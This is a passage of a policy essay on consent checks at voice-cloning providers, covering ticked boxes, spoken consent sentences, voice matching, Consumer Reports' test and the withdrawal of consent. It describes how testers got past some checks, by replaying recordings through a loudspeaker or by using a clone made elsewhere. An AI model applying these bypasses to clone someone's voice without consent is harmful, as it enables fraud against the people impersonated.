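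Base models are a closer call. An opt-out is defensible for them if speakers can attach it to the file without giving a voiceprint, and if developers publish their sources and check for objections before each training run. Even then, the man with the wedding speech won't have opted out. Developers could exclude recordings like his by default, since a video with forty views is easy to recognize as one its owner never meant for a wide audience, and leaving it out would hardly affect a base model.

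## Consent checks by voice-cloning providers

A provider's customer may not be the person being cloned, so a provider that follows an opt-in rule for cloning needs some way to verify the speaker's consent. These checks range from a ticked box to a comparison of voices. A fan who wants to clone a podcast host from ten seconds of her trailer would easily pass some of them.

### From a ticked box to a spoken sentence

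The weakest check is a box that customers tick to confirm they have permission to clone the voice. It gives the company grounds to ban a customer later and may make a fan stop and think, but it doesn't verify permission and won't stop a swindler.

Honest customers can also tick the box wrongly. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* describes how Lovo's program Genny had customers state that they held the rights needed to copy the voice in a sample. Someone with a clip from a Creative Commons video could agree to that in good faith, although, as Lee and colleagues point out, a copyright or dataset license isn't consent to voice cloning. Lovo's terms required written consent from every identifiable speaker, but the company didn't seem to check whether users had it.

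A provider can also store the declaration. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish speech system from the company PatientDesk AI that keeps each customer's statement of consent with the cloned voice. If the host complained, the company could look up the statement. It still wouldn't be evidence that she had agreed, and it would help find the fan only if the company knew who he was, which it may not if an account requires only an email address.

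A recording of the speaker reading a consent statement is better evidence, because the host's episodes are unlikely to contain one. But if the wording never changes, someone can reuse a genuine reading years later, for example after the host has left the network that asked for it, or take as long as they like to prepare a synthetic version. And if the provider doesn't check that the voice matches the sample, the fan can read the statement himself.

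A fresh sentence for each request makes old recordings useless. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from a company that hosts open AI models, provides code for a "voice consent gate" that works like this:

1. A language model writes two short sentences. One gives consent and names the cloning model. The other is about an everyday topic such as the weather, and adds a range of vowels and consonants.
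2. The speaker reads both into a microphone. Hugging Face recommends not accepting uploaded files.
3. Speech recognition software checks the reading against the text.
4. If they match, the cloning model starts and uses this same recording as its sample.

Because of the last step, if the fan reads the sentences himself, he gets a clone of his own voice, and the host's 200 hours of public recordings are no use to him.

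Hugging Face also suggests letting spoken consent unlock cloning from uploaded files, such as recordings already online. That would remove this protection, because the fan could read the sentence himself and then upload the host's trailer. To stop him, the provider has to compare the two voices, which Hugging Face mentions only as a possible improvement.

### Matching the voice to the recordings

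Alania-2 includes that comparison for only one of its two kinds of clone. An instant clone copies a voice from a sample of 3 to 30 seconds. For a professional clone, the company uses one to five minutes of speech to train an adapter, a small add-on to the base model.

PatientDesk requires anyone ordering a professional clone to have the speaker read a random Turkish sentence aloud in a browser. The system picks the sentence from about three million combinations, and the sentence expires after 15 minutes. Speech recognition must find the right words, and the speaker embedding of the reading must be close enough to that of the uploaded recordings. PatientDesk asks for separate consent to this biometric comparison and doesn't store the embeddings.

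In a test on 13 consenting speakers, the check rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of pairs of recordings from different people. Both rates are uncertain because the test was small. It had only 84 pairs of recordings by the same person, so a single rejection would have been 1.2%, and the 0.5% must be an estimate rather than a count. The 2,460 pairs from different people all came from the 78 pairings of the 13 speakers, so the eleven or so that passed could involve just one or two pairings of people with similar voices. The test also didn't cover someone who tries to cheat the check by finding a friend who sounds like the host.

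A more serious problem is that a good clone can pass as the real speaker. Alania-2's own instant clones had an average similarity to genuine recordings of 0.56 with a five-second sample and about 0.65 with 20 to 30 seconds. The threshold for passing the check is 0.45, so most clones would pass if the check uses the same measure, as seems likely. PatientDesk's service refuses to generate any sentence that a speaker currently has to read for the check, but other companies don't know which sentences those are.

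Requiring a live reading doesn't solve this, because software can make an impostor sound like the host in real time. In letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan cites a September 2025 study that found people with little money or technical skill could use such tools.

Human reviewers may not catch the fakes either. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) tested two forensic voice examiners on synthetic speech made from public recordings of public figures. The examiners recognized 94% of fully synthetic English sentences from a 2022 system, but only 65% of those from a 2024 version of ElevenLabs. They also correctly classified only 21 of 32 genuine Czech sentences. Two examiners are too few to represent the profession, but a provider's support staff would probably do no better.

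### Consumer Reports' test

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, announced the best-known test of voice-cloning providers in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* It picked six companies with free or cheap tools and a range of safeguards. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from audio anyone could find online.

Testers easily cloned a voice with four of the six providers. Brookman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only a ticked box or a similar declaration. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript let people open an account with just a name, an email address or both.

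Descript and Resemble AI made cloning harder. Descript required a recorded consent statement. According to NBC Miami, the main way to fake it was to clone the voice with another service first. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the researchers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. A rule that accepts only microphone input is weak by itself because a microphone also picks up sound from a loudspeaker.

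Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that Consumer Reports read the companies' privacy policies and sent them questions, which some didn't answer. Consumer Reports chose the six companies for their differences, so its findings can't show how common each practice is across the industry. But its test showed that someone with no special skills could use well-known services and a public recording to clone the speaker's voice.

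Consumer Reports recommended that providers have speakers read a unique script, collect credit card details to trace customers, and block clones of influential people. It also argued that companies with few safeguards may be breaking existing consumer protection laws.

No later audit of this kind seems to have appeared. Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED in April 2026, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). She asked ElevenLabs how many attempts at cloning without consent it had detected, and how many of these it had caught only after the clone existed. The answers would be more informative than another test of six companies, but they don't seem to be public.

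### What ElevenLabs and HeyGen do now

Like Alania-2, ElevenLabs has two levels of cloning. According to its voice guide, as posted in mid-2025, users making an instant clone only had to confirm that they had permission. A professional clone needed at least 30 minutes of clean audio, and the user had to read a text aloud within 10 seconds. Software then compared the reading with the uploads. After five failed attempts, the user had to ask the company to verify the voice manually.

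In October 2026 ElevenLabs still listed this comparison, now called Voice CAPTCHA, among its safeguards. The company's *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) doesn't specify whether Voice CAPTCHA covers instant clones, and its other descriptions mention the check only for professional clones.

Both companies check professional clones more strictly because those clones sound closer to the real voice. This reasoning is weak because many frauds don't need a perfect copy. A frightened grandmother on a bad phone line won't notice the difference. The stricter check also covers the clones that are harder to make from an ordinary person's posts. An instant clone needs only a few seconds of public audio, while a professional clone needs 30 clean minutes, which few people besides podcasters and broadcasters have online.

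A better argument for treating professional clones differently is that ElevenLabs lets users share them. ElevenLabs' *Can I share an AI-generated voice in the Voice Library?* limits sharing to professional clones that a human has verified, so the fan couldn't offer other customers an instant clone of the host, though he could still post the audio he made with it.

ElevenLabs also screens uploads against a list of "no-go voices" and blocks any that resemble them, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. The list covers hundreds of public figures, including officials, candidates and celebrities. It works like an opt-out registry, except that the company chooses who is on it. If the list had 500 names and the software wrongly matched one pair of voices in 10,000, about 5% of honest uploads would match somebody on it.

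Lists of blocked voices protect people whose clones could deceive the most listeners, but they don't cover the host or the man whose only public recording is a wedding speech. They also stop satire, because ElevenLabs screens a voice before it knows what the user will make it say. The company's *What are No-Go Voices?* describes the purpose as preventing misleading content, but the screening also blocks parodies that nobody would take seriously. Hassan asked the company how often the screening succeeds, and it doesn't seem to have published a figure.

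*HeyGen Voice* (2026) describes a stricter rule at HeyGen, which makes videos of people talking. The paper says the platform requires verified consent from the person whose voice a user wants to clone, and that both software and people review uploads and generated content. It gives no error rates for the consent check.

### What a check achieves in 10,000 requests

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests to clone a voice, and the speaker hasn't consented in 100 of them. If users only have to tick a box confirming consent, all 100 get through. A voice check that wrongly passes 2% of requests without consent and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest would let through 2 of the 100, but would also refuse 495 of the 9,900 requests with consent.

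The provider would turn away 593 requests, five in six of them from honest users. A failed check is therefore poor evidence of fraud, and the provider shouldn't ban anyone for failing one. Letting people try again reduces the number of honest users refused, but it gives dishonest users more chances to pass.

| Check | Honest requests refused | Requests without consent let through |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked box | 0 | 100 |
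| Voice check, one attempt | 495 | 2 |
| Voice check, two attempts | 25 | 4 |
| Voice check, five attempts | Almost none | 10 |

The table is calculated as if each attempt were independent, which is unrealistic. Someone with a sore throat will probably fail every time that day, and an impostor whose voice is nothing like the host's will keep failing too. Extra attempts would therefore change both columns less than the table shows.

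The 2% figure holds only if few cheats have a convincing synthetic voice. If ten of the 100 cheats used a clone that always passed, about 12 would get through on the first attempt. Those who fail can also try a competitor that only asks users to tick a box, so one company's check reduces misuse of its own service by more than it reduces cloning without consent overall.

Even so, the check seems well worth the trouble it causes. An honest user who fails can try again or ask for a manual review, but someone whose cloned voice is used in a robocall can't undo the call. Providers can lose fewer customers by making a second attempt easy.

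### Where the checks don't reach

A consent check is part of a company's service, not part of the model. Hugging Face's demonstration uses Chatterbox, an openly released model that anyone can download and run without the consent check. PatientDesk can enforce its check partly because it hasn't released Alania-2's weights. A developer who releases a model can build in a watermark, as *BanglaBox* (2026) does for Bangla speech. The watermark can help show that a clip is synthetic, but not that the speaker agreed.

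Checks at commercial services still matter, since many offenders choose whatever is easiest. Brookman told the senators that scammers mostly use commercial tools rather than build their own. President Biden's cloned voice came from ElevenLabs. But offenders may rely less on these services as open models get easier to use, now that one can run on a phone.

A live reading is also impossible for some of the people who would benefit most from a clone. Someone who has lost her speech to motor neurone disease may have years of home videos to copy, and she can agree in writing or with an eye-tracking device, but she can't read a sentence aloud. The software may wrongly reject someone with slurred speech because she no longer sounds like her old recordings. Providers need another route for these people, such as a video call in which a member of staff checks their identity and asks for their consent.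 People who expect to lose their speech could record their consent along with their voice while they still can.

A spoken sentence doesn't prove that the speaker understood what she was agreeing to or was free to refuse. A child can read it aloud, and so can an employee whose boss is standing beside him. A sentence that mentions cloning does make it harder to trick people. One reader of Hugging Face's post observed that a request to say something for a ringtone might fool someone, while a request to consent to cloning would not. But Hugging Face's suggested sentence names only the model. It would be better if it also named the use, since Lehrman thought he was recording for academic research.

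### When the speaker changes her mind

The host might agree to a clone for dubbing her show and regret it a year later. HeyGen lets people ask at any time for the removal of clones it has made of their voices. According to its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), ElevenLabs has a form for people who believe someone used their voice without consent, but withdrawing consent is a different request.

Deleting the clone is technically easy. An instant clone is little more than a stored sample, and Alania-2's professional clones are separate adapters, so the company can delete either without touching the base model. Removing a speaker's influence from a model trained on thousands of people is much harder. But deleting the clone doesn't remove audio people have already made with it, or any copy of the sample they kept.

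Removal has been only a partial remedy for 25 French voice actors whose voices were cloned without their consent. They got 47 cloned voice models taken off the platforms Fish Audio and VoiceDub, according to the OECD's *French Voice Actors Win Removal of AI-Cloned Voice Models* (2026), but they are still seeking damages.

A right to withdraw also creates problems for customers who acted honestly. A studio that has paid for an audiobook in a licensed voice can't easily record it again. The fairest rule is probably for the provider to stop generating new speech soon after the request, while customers keep what they have already published unless the contract says otherwise. The provider would have to confirm that the request came from the speaker, and could use the same voice check. Keeping the speaker's original consent recording would help settle disputes, but it is also a clean voice sample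 that somebody could steal.

### The people in the training data

All these checks protect the person whose voice a customer wants to copy, but they do little for the people whose recordings trained the base model. In PatientDesk's cloning experiments, every voice belonged to someone who had agreed or came from an existing research dataset. But Alania-2's training set included 1,772 hours of speech from YODAS, the YouTube collection, which software had sorted by speaker into about 20,000 groups. The researchers mention the videos' Creative Commons terms but don't describe asking any of these speakers for permission.

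Another model, VoxCPM2, generated the other 90% of the training speech using invented voices. This keeps many real people's recordings out of Alania-2's training data, but VoxCPM2 must have been trained on human speech.

Software that compares voices can also be trained on recordings used without consent. One of the models Kato used to recognize Japanese voice actors was reportedly trained on nearly 7 million clips from commercial visual novels, a type of story-based video game, without the actors' consent. Kato found no ready-made alternative for such voices that relied on consenting speakers. To protect actors from cloning, a provider could therefore end up using a tool trained on their recordings without their consent.

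Every speaker recorded for *BanglaBox* gave written consent to research use and was paid above local market rates. But *BanglaBox* used these recordings to adapt an existing model, so the consent doesn't cover the speakers whose recordings trained the original.

A developer could reply that speakers mainly fear being cloned, and that a reliable consent check removes this danger. That is reasonable for a company that keeps its model private and checks every clone, but not for companies such as PatientDesk that make instant clones on the customer's word, or for anyone who releases model weights. It also doesn't answer the Illinois narrators, who object partly to synthetic voices that take their work without imitating any of them. As they complain, companies ask more of customers who clone a voice than of themselves when they train on one.

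Consumer Reports treated cloning and training separately, and recommended that companies train only on recordings from people who had consented. It also found that some providers reserved the right to train on their customers' voices. The host could therefore pass a strict check to clone herself, and the provider could still use her voice to train its next base model under its terms of service. The provider could easily ask her about training while she records for the check.
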